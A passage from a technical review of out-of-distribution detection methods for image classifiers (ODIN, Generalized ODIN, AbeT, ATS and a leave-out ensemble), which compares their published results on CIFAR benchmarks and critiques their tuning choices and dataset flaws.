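The two minus signs cancel, so each pixel's value increases if its gradient is positive and decreases if it is negative. Liang and colleagues took the idea from adversarial examples, where an attacker takes a similar step to lower the confidence in the correct label. ODIN raises the confidence in the label the network predicts, so it does not need the correct label. The classifier still labels the unaltered image. ODIN adds a second pass through the network and computes the gradient once.

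Liang and colleagues used a step size of ε = 0.0014 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for those trained on CIFAR-100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0014 is about a third of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

ODIN's best-known result comes from a 100-layer DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. In a DenseNet, layers receive the outputs of several earlier layers. The anomalies were patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The table gives FPR95 for this network and for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. In the table, LSUN is a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

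| Anomalous images | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-100, confidence | CIFAR-100, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8% | 7.5% | 82.2% | 57.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 11.4% | 69.4% | 18.6% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 3.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The 4.3% is therefore close to ODIN's best result on photographs. With 100 classes, the detector still accepted more than half of the resized images and all of the Gaussian noise. ODIN's published figures for uniform noise on CIFAR-100, an FPR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 99.5%, are inconsistent. If the threshold accepts every anomaly, the 5% of ordinary images below it score lower than every anomaly, so AUROC cannot exceed 95%.

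### Why a small step separates images

Each pixel moves by ε in the helpful direction, so the total rise in log confidence is approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients:

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of the OOD images, even among images with the same softmax confidence. The step therefore tends to separate the scores of an ordinary image and an anomaly that started with the same confidence. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection can get worse.

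Temperature also affects this step, which one can see by writing out the gradient. With ŷ for the predicted class,

∇ₓ log S(x; T) = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ(x; T) ∇ₓ(z_ŷ − zᵢ)

The term for the predicted class is zero. At T = 1, a confident image has probabilities near zero for all the other classes, so the whole sum nearly vanishes and the step can hardly raise its score. This is awkward, because confident images are mostly the ordinary ones that the step should lift. At high temperature all the probabilities are close to 1/K, and the gradient no longer fades as the network becomes more confident. ODIN then ranks inputs by approximately

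(z_max − z̄) + ε ‖∇ₓ(z_max − z̄)‖₁

Suppose z_max − z̄ is 6 for both a familiar photograph and an anomaly, and their gradient sums are 1,000 and 400, respectively. With ε = 0.0014, the photograph scores 7.4 and the anomaly 6.56. The formula for these scores follows from the definitions above. Liang and colleagues' explanation for high temperatures, based on U₁ and U₂, covers only the unperturbed score.

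### Temperature and perturbation apart

On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that raising T improved detection even without the perturbation. The perturbation also helped by itself at T = 1, and using both worked better overall than using either alone.

An early version of their paper makes it possible to put numbers on the temperature's share. In that version Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each set of anomalies. For cropped LSUN images, the best ε was 0 on all three networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the whole improvement came from setting T to 1,000:

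| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | FPR95 at T = 1 | FPR95 at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 39.3% | 8.7% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 35.0% | 21.8% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 layers | 34.6% | 23.0% |

The same temperature removed more than three-quarters of the false acceptances on the DenseNet but only slightly more than a third on the other two networks, although all three started with similar rates. On the MNIST digit classifier, also at T = 1,000 without a perturbation, FPR95 for printed letters fell only from 10.3% to 8.7%.

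In the final version, Liang and colleagues also report that ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN and tested on cropped TinyImageNet had an FPR95 of 6.6%, instead of the headline 4.3%. If this tuning again gave ε = 0, which seems likely although they do not state it, temperature alone lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 6.6% and the perturbation lowered it by a further 2.3 points. On resized TinyImageNet, temperature alone would have lowered FPR95 from 40.7% to 14.9%, and the perturbation would have halved that to 7.5%.

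Temperature did not help with the closest anomalies. In the early version, Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as anomalies. For all three architectures, the best of the ten temperatures they tried was 1. A very small perturbation lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1% and raised its AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. They also measured the statistical distance between the normal and anomalous images, using maximum mean discrepancy. ODIN's FPR95 fell as this distance grew, from 81.1% for the 20 held-out classes (distance 0.057) to 46.3% for resized TinyImageNet (0.095) and 20.9% for cropped LSUN (0.43).

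### Tuning on anomalies

The main objection to ODIN is that Liang and colleagues used OOD images to choose its settings. A deployed system faces anomalies that nobody has collected in advance. If its operators had a representative sample of them, they could also use it to train a better detector. The objection applies most strongly to the early version, because its tuning and test images came from the same collections.

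In the final version, Liang and colleagues chose the settings for every test using one separate dataset, iSUN, and kept T at 1,000 throughout. Using a separate dataset is fairer, but iSUN is not very different from the test data. Like LSUN, it consists of scenes, and Liang and colleagues shrank its images to 32 by 32 pixels, as they did for two of the test sets.

They also tuned ODIN on each of seven collections in turn and tested it on the others. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the choice of tuning data mattered little, with one exception. Even when tuned on Gaussian noise, ODIN kept an FPR95 of 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet. The exception was tuning on cropped LSUN, which raised FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the 40.7% of plain confidence. This is decent evidence that an operator can tune on one kind of far-OOD image and detect another. The evidence doesn't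 cover near-OOD images, for which the early version reported a different best temperature.

The two versions give some idea of how much direct tuning helped. On CIFAR-10 with cropped LSUN images, FPR95 was 8.7% with settings tuned on that set and 11.4% with settings tuned on iSUN. The CIFAR-100 figures do not allow the same comparison, because something besides the tuning must have changed. For cropped TinyImageNet, both versions list T = 1,000, ε = 0.002 and a baseline of 67.8%, yet ODIN's FPR95 is 17.3% in one and 26.9% in the other.

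*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) introduces a training loss meant to make the classifier itself less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The loss uses artificial anomalies that a generative model produces near the edge of the training distribution. Plain softmax confidence on a classifier trained this way typically beat ODIN on an ordinary classifier, and applying ODIN to the new classifier improved detection further. The method avoids the need to choose real anomalies for training, but it requires a second model and a new training run.

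### Generalized ODIN: a temperature learned in training

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for OOD images from both parts of the method. They chose ε by trying six values and keeping the one that gave the highest total score on held-out in-distribution images. They reasoned that the perturbation raises the scores of ordinary images more than those of anomalies, so a step that raises ordinary scores a lot should also widen the gap between the two.

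For the temperature they started from a point about probability. A softmax output is conditional on the input being in-distribution, an event they call d_in. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

An anomalous image might have a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is the quotient, 0.9, which is high even though both probabilities are low. A detector would do better using either probability than their quotient.

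Hsu and colleagues therefore built the classifier's logits as a quotient:

zᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

A small extra layer in the network computes g(x), which lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a temperature that differs from image to image. In their most robust version, hᵢ(x) is the cosine of the angle between the network's internal features for the image and a learned vector for class i. Training uses the standard loss and only in-distribution data. For detection, they discard g and the softmax and score each perturbed image by its largest hᵢ, so the temperature affects the score only through training.

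The table gives FPR95 for DenseNets. "Untuned" ODIN is a version with T fixed at 1,000 and ε chosen using only in-distribution images. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Training data | Anomalous images | Confidence | ODIN, tuned on anomalies | ODIN, untuned | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 43.7% | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.4% |
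| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

When Hsu and colleagues tested ODIN on CIFAR-10 without OOD images for tuning, it lost most of its advantage, and its AUROC was below that of plain confidence on five of the eight sets of anomalies. However, the comparison has two weaknesses. First, they copied the tuned figures from another paper, which used the same architecture but a different trained network. That may be why untuned ODIN beats the tuned version on two of the CIFAR-100 tests. Second, the smallest ε they considered was 0.0025, well above the 0.0014 that worked best for Liang and colleagues on CIFAR-10. If both groups measured pixels on the same scale, the untuned version may have taken too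 large a step.

Generalized ODIN's own results are much stronger, but it requires retraining the classifier with the new output layer. This lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.0% to 75.9%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't guarantee that h and g will behave like the two probabilities.

They also found a case where both forms of ODIN did worse than the confidence baseline. DomainNet contains 345 classes of object in several styles, including photographs, sketches and quick drawings. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes. When the anomalies were quick drawings of the same classes, AUROC was 78.8% for the baseline, 96.4% for untuned ODIN and 96.9% for Generalized ODIN. When the anomalies were photographs of the other classes, the figures were 75.1%, 69.9% and 69.8%. This agrees with the result for held-out classes of CIFAR-100,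 where the best temperature was 1. In both experiments, ODIN's advantage on images that look different did not extend to familiar-looking images of new classes.

### AbeT: a learned temperature with the energy score

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, kept the learned temperature and the cosine outputs of Generalized ODIN but used the temperature in the score. They combined it with the energy score of Liu and colleagues. Putting a learned temperature T(x) into that score gives

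T(x) log Σᵢ exp(hᵢ(x)/T(x))

A familiar image should have a low temperature, which makes the sum large. The factor T(x) in front works against this, so LeVine and colleagues removed it. Their score, AbeT, is

log Σᵢ exp(hᵢ(x)/T(x))

An invented example with ten classes shows why this matters. Suppose two images both have h = 0.8 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and the network assigns a temperature of 0.1 to the familiar image and 0.5 to the anomaly. The logarithm is 8.0 for the familiar image and 2.6 for the anomaly. Multiplying by the temperature changes these to 0.80 and 1.32, which ranks the anomaly higher. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, removing the temperature factor cut average FPR95 from 76.1% to 31.2%.

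Part of AbeT's performance comes from the cosine outputs. Replacing them with standard logits raised FPR95 on CIFAR-10 against images of textures from 15.3% to 42.6%. The input perturbation made AbeT worse, so it needs only one pass through the network.

Training includes no anomalies, but according to LeVine and colleagues, the network learns when to raise the temperature from its own mistakes. A lower temperature reduces the loss on an image that the network labels correctly, and a higher one reduces the loss when the network is confidently wrong. The network therefore learns to raise the temperature for the kinds of images it often mislabels, which anomalies tend to resemble.

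They tested this account on MNIST, where a network soon stops making mistakes, with textures as the anomalies:

| Training epoch | Training accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 37.3% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| 6 | 96.0% | 79.6% |
| 7 | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 7.9% |

An AUROC of 7.9% is far below chance. Textures outranked digits in about 92% of pairs, so the detector separated the two groups but ranked them in the wrong order. This may be connected to a disagreement between the two papers. Hsu and colleagues expected g to be small for unfamiliar inputs, whereas LeVine and colleagues need the same quantity, from the same kind of layer, to be large. The MNIST result would make sense if g is large for unfamiliar inputs while a network still makes many mistakes, and small once it makes almost none. This is a conjecture, and the poor result after the first epoch shows that having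 many mistakes to learn from is not enough.

AbeT therefore assumes that the classifier still makes a fair number of errors on its training data, which an operator can check before relying on AbeT. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, AbeT and every other detector also had trouble with in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong. Across the detectors, FPR95 ranged from 11% to 37% when the in-distribution images were correctly classified, and from 39% to 85% when they were misclassified. The baseline's original tests seem to have left out misclassified images, so they would not have revealed this problem.

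### ATS: a temperature from the inner layers

Generalized ODIN and AbeT require a new training run. Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues (2024), in *ATS*, compute a temperature for each image from an existing classifier. ATS stands for adaptive temperature scaling. Before use, the operator runs the training images through the network and records the average activation of each of several layers, counting negative values as zero. For a new image x, the detector compares each layer's average with the recorded ones. If F is the share of training images with an average no higher than that of x, the layer's p-value is

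p = 2 min(F, 1 − F)

This is close to 1 for a typical image and close to 0 for an image whose activation is unusually high or low. ATS combines the layers by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling several statistical tests:

T(x) = −2 Σ log p, summed over the layers

With five layers, the temperature is 6.9 if every layer has p = 0.5 and 46.1 if every layer has p = 0.01. The detector divides the logits by this temperature and then applies any score based on the scaled logits, so unusual images get flatter outputs and lower confidence. An activation outside the whole range of the training images would give p = 0 and an infinite temperature, so the code must handle this case.

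Two images with identical logits have the same confidence and entropy at any fixed temperature, but ATS can separate them if their inner layers respond differently. Unlike a fixed temperature, ATS can also change how inputs are ranked in a two-class network or by the max-logit score.

On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ATS reduced the average FPR95 of softmax confidence over eight sets of anomalies from 78.5% to 31.2%. The largest gains were on images very unlike the training data, such as MNIST digits, where FPR95 fell from 81.6% to 6.2%. On Places365, a collection of ordinary scenes, FPR95 rose from 82.3% to 87.0%, and Krumpl and colleagues say they could not extract useful information from the inner layers for this dataset. ATS needs no OOD images or retraining, but it needs access to the inner layers and the training data. It also relies on anomalies changing the average activation,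 which a photograph of a new kind of object may not do. On ImageNet, ATS lowered FPR95 by an average of 7.9 points across the seven scores tested, compared with 29.6 points on CIFAR-100.

### ODIN in later comparisons

ODIN performed well at first. Hsu and colleagues cite an independent comparison of 15 detectors that confirmed its performance and ranked it above popular alternatives such as deep ensembles. Yet the 2021 *Unified Survey* still described plain softmax confidence as a baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass". Tests with a wider choice of anomalies help to explain why both statements could be true.

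In Krumpl and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, ODIN reduced the average FPR95 from 78.5% to 54.3%, but most of the reduction came from a few datasets. FPR95 fell from 81.6% to 6.8% on MNIST digits and from 68.8% to 30.0% on cropped LSUN. It barely changed on textures (85.3% to 85.5%) and rose on Places365 (82.3% to 86.1%). ODIN might therefore greatly help an operator who expects sensor faults or completely foreign images, but not one who expects unfamiliar scenes.

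ODIN's advantage was also small when the classifier had 1,000 classes. LeVine and colleagues list FPR95 for ImageNet classifiers, averaged over four sets of anomalies:

| Detector | Average FPR95 on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.0% |
| ODIN | 73.0% |
| Energy score | 71.0% |
| Generalized ODIN | 52.8% |
| AbeT | 40.0% |
| Energy score with ASH | 16.7% |
| AbeT with ASH | 3.7% |

The value for softmax confidence comes from the paper's four separate results, which average about 77%. The paper's summary table instead gives 63.9%, which would make ODIN worse than the baseline.

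ASH, a method from 2022, simplifies a network's activations before the logits are computed, mostly by setting small ones to zero. Adding ASH to the energy score reduced FPR95 by 54 points, whereas ODIN's temperature and perturbation together reduced it by four points compared with softmax confidence. By 2024 the largest gains on ImageNet therefore came from changing the activations used to compute the logits. A learned temperature still helped, and replacing the energy score with AbeT while keeping ASH lowered FPR95 by another 13 points.

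## Softmax confidence plus entropy: the leave-out ensemble of 2018

ODIN and the successors described so far do not include entropy in the detection score. Vyas and colleagues added it to the score, and also used it in the loss that trains the classifiers and in the small perturbation applied to the input. Their method also averages five networks, so good overall results do not show that adding entropy to confidence helps. Their ablations, which change one part at a time, are better evidence of whether it does.

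### Five networks, each with a fifth of the classes left out

To train classifiers to be uncertain about anomalies, Vyas and colleagues used part of the training data as a substitute for real anomalies. They randomly divided the classes into five equal groups and trained five networks, each of which treats a different group as out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-100, each network learns to classify 80 classes and treats the other 20 as anomalies. On CIFAR-10, the split is eight and two.

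The loss has two parts:

L = C + β max(m + H_in − H_out, 0)

C is the usual classification loss on the in-distribution images. H_in is the average entropy of the softmax output on those images, H_out is the average on images from the left-out classes, and β sets the weight of the second term. Vyas and colleagues set the margin m to 0.4. If H_in is 0.5 and H_out is 0.7, the difference is 0.2 short of the margin, which adds 0.2β to the loss. If H_in stays at 0.5 and H_out rises to 0.9, the second term is zero and the network trains only on classification.

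A network with 80 classes can have an entropy of up to log 80, or 4.38, so a margin of 0.4 requires only a modest difference in entropy. Vyas and colleagues found that maximizing the entropy of left-out images led to overfitting, which the margin helped prevent. The loss uses entropies computed without temperature scaling (T = 1).

They describe the training as self-supervised because all the images in the loss come from the original dataset. However, they used real anomalies to select the network and the detector's settings. These came from iSUN, the collection of scenes that Liang and colleagues used to tune ODIN. After every epoch, they measured how well the network detected iSUN images, and they kept the version with the lowest detection error, provided that its accuracy was within two points of the best so far. They acknowledge the need for such a dataset as a limitation.

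### Scoring a new image

At test time, the detector does the following for each of the five networks:

1. It computes the softmax output for the image x at T = 1,000, and the entropy H of that output.
2. It computes the gradient of H with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε = 0.002 in the direction that lowers the entropy.
3. It runs the altered image x̂ through the same network and computes confidence minus entropy, again at T = 1,000.

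The step on the pixels is

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ H(x; T))

and the detection score is the sum over the five networks:

O(x) = Σⱼ [Sⱼ(x̂ⱼ; T) − Hⱼ(x̂ⱼ; T)]

Each network has its own altered copy of the image. The class label comes from a separate calculation, which adds the five networks' ordinary softmax outputs for the unaltered image and picks the class with the largest total. A network contributes zero for the classes it left out.

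Four of the networks have learned to recognise dogs and should give a photograph of a dog a high score, while the fifth has learned to give uncertain predictions for dogs. All five should give uncertain predictions for a real anomaly, so the dog photograph still gets a higher total score even though one network scores it low.

At high temperature, lowering the entropy means raising the variance of the logits, whereas ODIN's step raises the gap between the largest logit and the mean. Vyas and colleagues argue that their step lowers the entropy of in-distribution images much more than that of anomalies. In their ablations, they vary the size of their step but do not compare the step with ODIN's.

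The method requires an operator to train and store five networks. Each new image then takes ten forward passes and five gradient computations, compared with two forward passes and one gradient computation for ODIN. To reduce the computation, Vyas and colleagues suggest that the networks could share most of their layers, and they recommend three networks instead of five where computing time is critical.

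### What the sum adds to the score

To compare the scores, Vyas and colleagues used an ensemble of DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, with iSUN images as the anomalies. The networks are the same in every row:

| Score | FPR95, T = 1 | AUROC, T = 1 | FPR95, T = 1,000 | AUROC, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 50.52% | 88.69% | 22.71% | 95.65% |
| Entropy | 36.23% | 91.92% | 37.00% | 93.33% |
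| Confidence minus entropy | 38.57% | 91.44% | 22.95% | 95.69% |

They conclude that the combined score at T = 1,000 performed best, followed by confidence at the same temperature. The combined score leads by only 0.04 points on AUROC and by 0.03 or 0.04 points on three other measures, and it trails by 0.24 points on FPR95. Both scores use the same trained networks, so chance in training does not explain the difference on this ensemble, but the ranking could easily reverse on another. Over five random divisions of the classes, the FPR95 of such ensembles on similar images had a standard deviation of about three to four points.

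At T = 1, the combined score is slightly worse than entropy alone on both measures. Its results lie about 85% of the way from confidence's results to entropy's, which fits the earlier calculation that entropy usually dominates the sum at this temperature.

Entropy probably outperforms confidence by a wide margin at T = 1 in large part because the loss trains the networks to separate ordinary and left-out images by their entropy at that temperature. A standard classifier isn't trained this way, so entropy may not have the same advantage there.

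Most of the improvement comes from the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 1,000 lowers the FPR95 of confidence by almost 28 points, without any entropy in the score. The ablation changes the temperature both in the score and in the gradient that determines the step on the input, so some of those 28 points may come from a better step.

For the combined score, Vyas and colleagues also tried other temperatures:

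| T | FPR95 of the sum | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.57% | 91.44% |
| 10 | 27.84% | 94.86% |
| 100 | 24.44% | 95.60% |
| 1,000 | 22.95% | 95.69% |
| 5,000 | 22.70% | 95.66% |

At T = 5,000, the combined score gives almost the same result as confidence alone at T = 1,000, which had an FPR95 of 22.71% and an AUROC of 95.65%. This is expected from the algebra, because entropy's contribution to the sum shrinks faster than confidence's as T rises. In a network with 80 classes, if the logits differed as much as those of inputs A and B in the earlier example, the two terms would have equal weight at about T = 190. Entropy would supply about 95% of the difference in score between two inputs at T = 10, 65% at T = 100, 16% at T = 1,000 and 4% at T = 5,000. These shares are illustrative, and the approximation behind them is rough at T = 10.

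The sum is therefore most likely to be a real mixture of the two scores around T = 100, but the published results for confidence alone and entropy alone cover only T = 1 and T = 1,000. They don't show whether the sum beats both of its parts at T = 10 or T = 100. Testing this would take little compute because it needs no new training.

The same gap may leave out a better result for entropy. At T = 10 the combined score has an AUROC of 94.86%, above entropy's 91.92% at T = 1 and 93.33% at T = 1,000. If the sum at T = 10 consists mostly of entropy, entropy alone might do nearly as well at that temperature.

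Rounding could also have made entropy less effective at T = 1,000. Most neural networks use 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent entropies near 4.38 only in steps of about 0.00000048. At this temperature, one step corresponds to a difference of about 1 in the variance of the logits, so images whose variances differ by less than that may get the same entropy. This explanation is a guess, as Vyas and colleagues do not discuss precision.

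### The loss and the input step matter more

Each row of the next table changes only one part of the method. The ensemble, training data and anomalies are of the same kind as before.

| Change | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 22.95% | 95.69% |
| Leave entropy out of the score | 22.71% | 95.65% |
| Use three networks | 32.37% | 93.50% |
| Set T to 1 | 38.57% | 91.44% |
| Divide the classes by hand | 40.16% | 91.57% |
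| Push the entropy difference up without a margin | 50.70% | 88.26% |
| Take no step on the input | 53.51% | 90.75% |
| Use an extra "anomaly" class instead of the entropy loss | 84.09% | 68.96% |

Leaving entropy out of the score changes FPR95 by a quarter of a point, while every other change in the table raises it by at least nine points. Entropy still seems to matter a great deal in this method as a training target, and perhaps as a guide for the input step. Vyas and colleagues call the loss the major factor in their improvement over ODIN.

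The 84.09% probably exaggerates the value of the loss. For that row, the networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with one additional label for all left-out images. The ensemble classified only 54% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 80% for the full method and about 78% for a single ordinary DenseNet, so it is a weak baseline. Five ordinary classifiers, each trained on all 100 classes, with the same score and step, would be a more informative one. The ablations do not include this comparison, so the benefit of leaving classes out can't be separated from the benefit of averaging five networks.

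The step on the input has a clearer effect. FPR95 falls steadily from 53.51% with no step to 34.64% at ε = 0.000625 and 22.95% at ε = 0.002, then rises to 29.07% at ε = 0.003. The step barely changes accuracy, which varies by less than half a point across this series.

To divide the classes by hand, Vyas and colleagues grouped those with similar meanings and spread each group over the five networks. A network that left out one kind of flower would therefore still learn to classify other flowers. FPR95 was 17 points higher with this division than with a random one, although such close substitutes might be expected to make the best training material. Perhaps it is hard for a network to be confident about most flowers and uncertain about one. The iSUN scenes are also quite unlike the CIFAR-100 classes, so training on close anomalies may not help to detect them.

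FPR95 was 32.37% with three networks, 22.95% with five, 28.71% with ten and 23.85% with twenty. There is no obvious reason why ten should be worse than both five and twenty, so differences of about five points in these results may be due to chance. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of networks, from 76.41% to 82.33%.

Vyas and colleagues also chose the network versions, the step size and the temperature on iSUN, and then ran the ablations on iSUN. The full method was therefore tested on the same images used to pick it as the best of many variants, which probably makes it look a little better than it should compared with the other rows.

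### The comparison with ODIN

For the main comparison, Vyas and colleagues used the cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN that Liang and colleagues released, plus two sets of noise images. The table gives FPR95 for ensembles trained on CIFAR-100. The last column shows the mean and standard deviation over five random divisions of the classes.

| Network | Anomalous images | ODIN | Ensemble, main result | Ensemble, five divisions |
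|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 17.3% | 8.3% | 10.3 ± 1.3% |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 44.3% | 20.5% | 26.6 ± 4.2% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, cropped | 17.6% | 14.7% | 17.0 ± 1.3% |
| DenseNet | LSUN, resized | 44.0% | 16.2% | 20.2 ± 2.8% |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, cropped | 43.9% | 9.2% | 10.4 ± 2.2% |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet, resized | 55.9% | 24.5% | 29.8 ± 5.1% |
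| Wide ResNet | LSUN, cropped | 39.6% | 14.2% | 15.5 ± 1.4% |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN, resized | 56.5% | 16.5% | 22.5 ± 6.1% |

The ensemble's main results are better than its averages in all eight rows and in the eight corresponding tests on CIFAR-10. The main results probably come from favourable divisions, so the averages are more reliable. The averages still beat ODIN in every test, although on cropped LSUN with the DenseNet the difference is well within one standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average FPR95 on these four image sets ranged from 1.3% to 4.6%, compared with 3.8% to 25.5% for ODIN.

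The comparison favours ODIN in tuning, because its figures match those in the early version of Liang and colleagues' paper, with settings tuned on each test set, whereas Vyas and colleagues tuned only on iSUN. But the ensemble has the advantage of using five networks instead of one. An average over five ordinary networks, using ODIN's score, would have been a closer comparison.

### Noise images

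The ensemble did much worse on random noise. With Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 99.9% of the uniform noise images and 98.3% of the Gaussian ones. With DenseNets, it accepted 79.7% and 38.5%. ODIN's figures in the same table are all 1% or lower. Vyas and colleagues describe their method as "slightly worse" on uniform noise and on some of the Gaussian results, which understates the difference.

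The AUROC figures for Wide ResNets look less alarming, at 83.4% for uniform noise and 93.0% for Gaussian noise. These values are compatible with an FPR95 near 100% if the noise images score below most CIFAR-100 images but above the lowest 5%. Noise images are statistically very similar, so a network is likely to give them nearly identical scores. A slight shift in those scores can then move almost the whole set across the threshold.

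The results for the five divisions fit this explanation. With Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, the mean FPR95 was 47.7% for one kind of noise and 67.5% for the other, with standard deviations of 47 and 44 points. With DenseNets on CIFAR-10, one kind of noise had a mean of 14.4% and a standard deviation of 31.8 points. That is almost exactly what one would see if four ensembles accepted no noise and the fifth accepted about 70%. (The labels "uniform" and "Gaussian" may have changed places between the two tables of results. For DenseNets on CIFAR-100, the main results are 79.7% and 38.5%, and the averages are 38.8% and 82.2%.)

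The left-out classes contain only photographs, so training does not directly teach the networks to be uncertain about noise. Training the same ensemble twice with different random divisions could therefore produce one detector that catches a failing camera sensor and another that misses it. ODIN, when tuned on iSUN, also missed the Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100.

### An independent rerun

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, retrained the ensemble using public code that the original researchers pointed them to. They kept iSUN as the tuning set and added several new kinds of anomaly. They report accuracy at the 95% threshold, with normal and anomalous inputs weighted equally. FPR95 is 195% minus twice this accuracy.

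The rerun's results on the resized images were still good. For DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 12.1% on resized TinyImageNet and 8.5% on resized LSUN, both better than the original figures. The rerun's ensembles also did much better on noise, accepting none in three of the four combinations of network and training data. In the fourth, DenseNets on CIFAR-100, they accepted 3.6% of one kind of noise and 32.6% of the other. This improvement may be luck, because the noise results varied so much between random divisions.

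Results on the new anomalies were more mixed. The next table compares the rerun on CIFAR-100 with plain softmax confidence from a single ordinary network, which Techapanurak and colleagues also tested. STL-10 is another collection of object photographs, and Food-101 contains photographs of dishes. Techapanurak and colleagues shrank both to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Anomalous images | DenseNet, confidence | DenseNet, ensemble | Wide ResNet, confidence | Wide ResNet, ensemble |
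|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 78.4% | 98.4% | 78.0% | 98.0% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 77.1% | 97.8% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| STL-10 | 76.5% | 96.3% | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| MNIST digits | 81.6% | 99.3% | 82.6% | 98.6% |
| Food-101 | 84.4% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 77.4% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 76.3% |

On resized images of scenes and objects, the ensemble's AUROC was about 20 points higher than a single network's. On house numbers it was slightly lower, despite the ensemble's five classifiers, special loss and input step. At the 95% threshold, the ensemble accepted more than 90% of the house numbers. When the training data was CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 94.4% for the DenseNets and 91.8% for the Wide ResNets, so the problem was most severe with 100 classes.

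A person could easily tell house numbers from every CIFAR-100 class, so the failure suggests that the ensemble did not learn to detect unfamiliar content in general. The original experiments were unlikely to reveal this because all their photographic anomalies came from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN.

Techapanurak and colleagues compared the ensemble with five of their own networks, whose outputs are cosines like those in Generalized ODIN. With DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, their networks reached an AUROC of 98.2% on house numbers, but the leave-out ensemble did better on STL-10, with 96.3% against their 92.0%. Their method does not need anomalous examples for tuning, and it does not perturb the input.

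### A black frame around the cropped images

Techapanurak and colleagues also noticed that the released files of cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images have a black frame two pixels wide, which they take to be a mistake. The images measure 36 by 36 pixels, while CIFAR images measure 32 by 32. A framed image is still a legitimate anomaly, but the frame makes it easier to detect.

They tested the ensemble with and without the frame. For DenseNets trained on CIFAR-100, removing the frame raised FPR95 from 4.8% to 17.4% on cropped TinyImageNet and from 16.3% to 44.5% on cropped LSUN. For those trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 5.3% and from 3.7% to 12.9%, respectively. Much of the ensemble's success on cropped images therefore came from the frame. Removing it also lowered ODIN's AUROC for DenseNets on CIFAR-100, by about six points on cropped TinyImageNet and seven on cropped LSUN.

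Some later researchers corrected the problem. *DOS* (2023), a paper on choosing anomalies for training, uses cropped LSUN images with the border removed "for a fair and realistic comparison".

### Resized images that need no classifier to detect

The resized sets have a less visible flaw, and they matter more for judging the combined score because the tuning and all the ablations used iSUN, another set of shrunken images. Later work adopted the same images. For example, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) compares a new method with ODIN and the leave-out ensemble on the cropped and resized sets.

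*CSI* (2020) includes a test that involves no neural network. It measures how rough an image is by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

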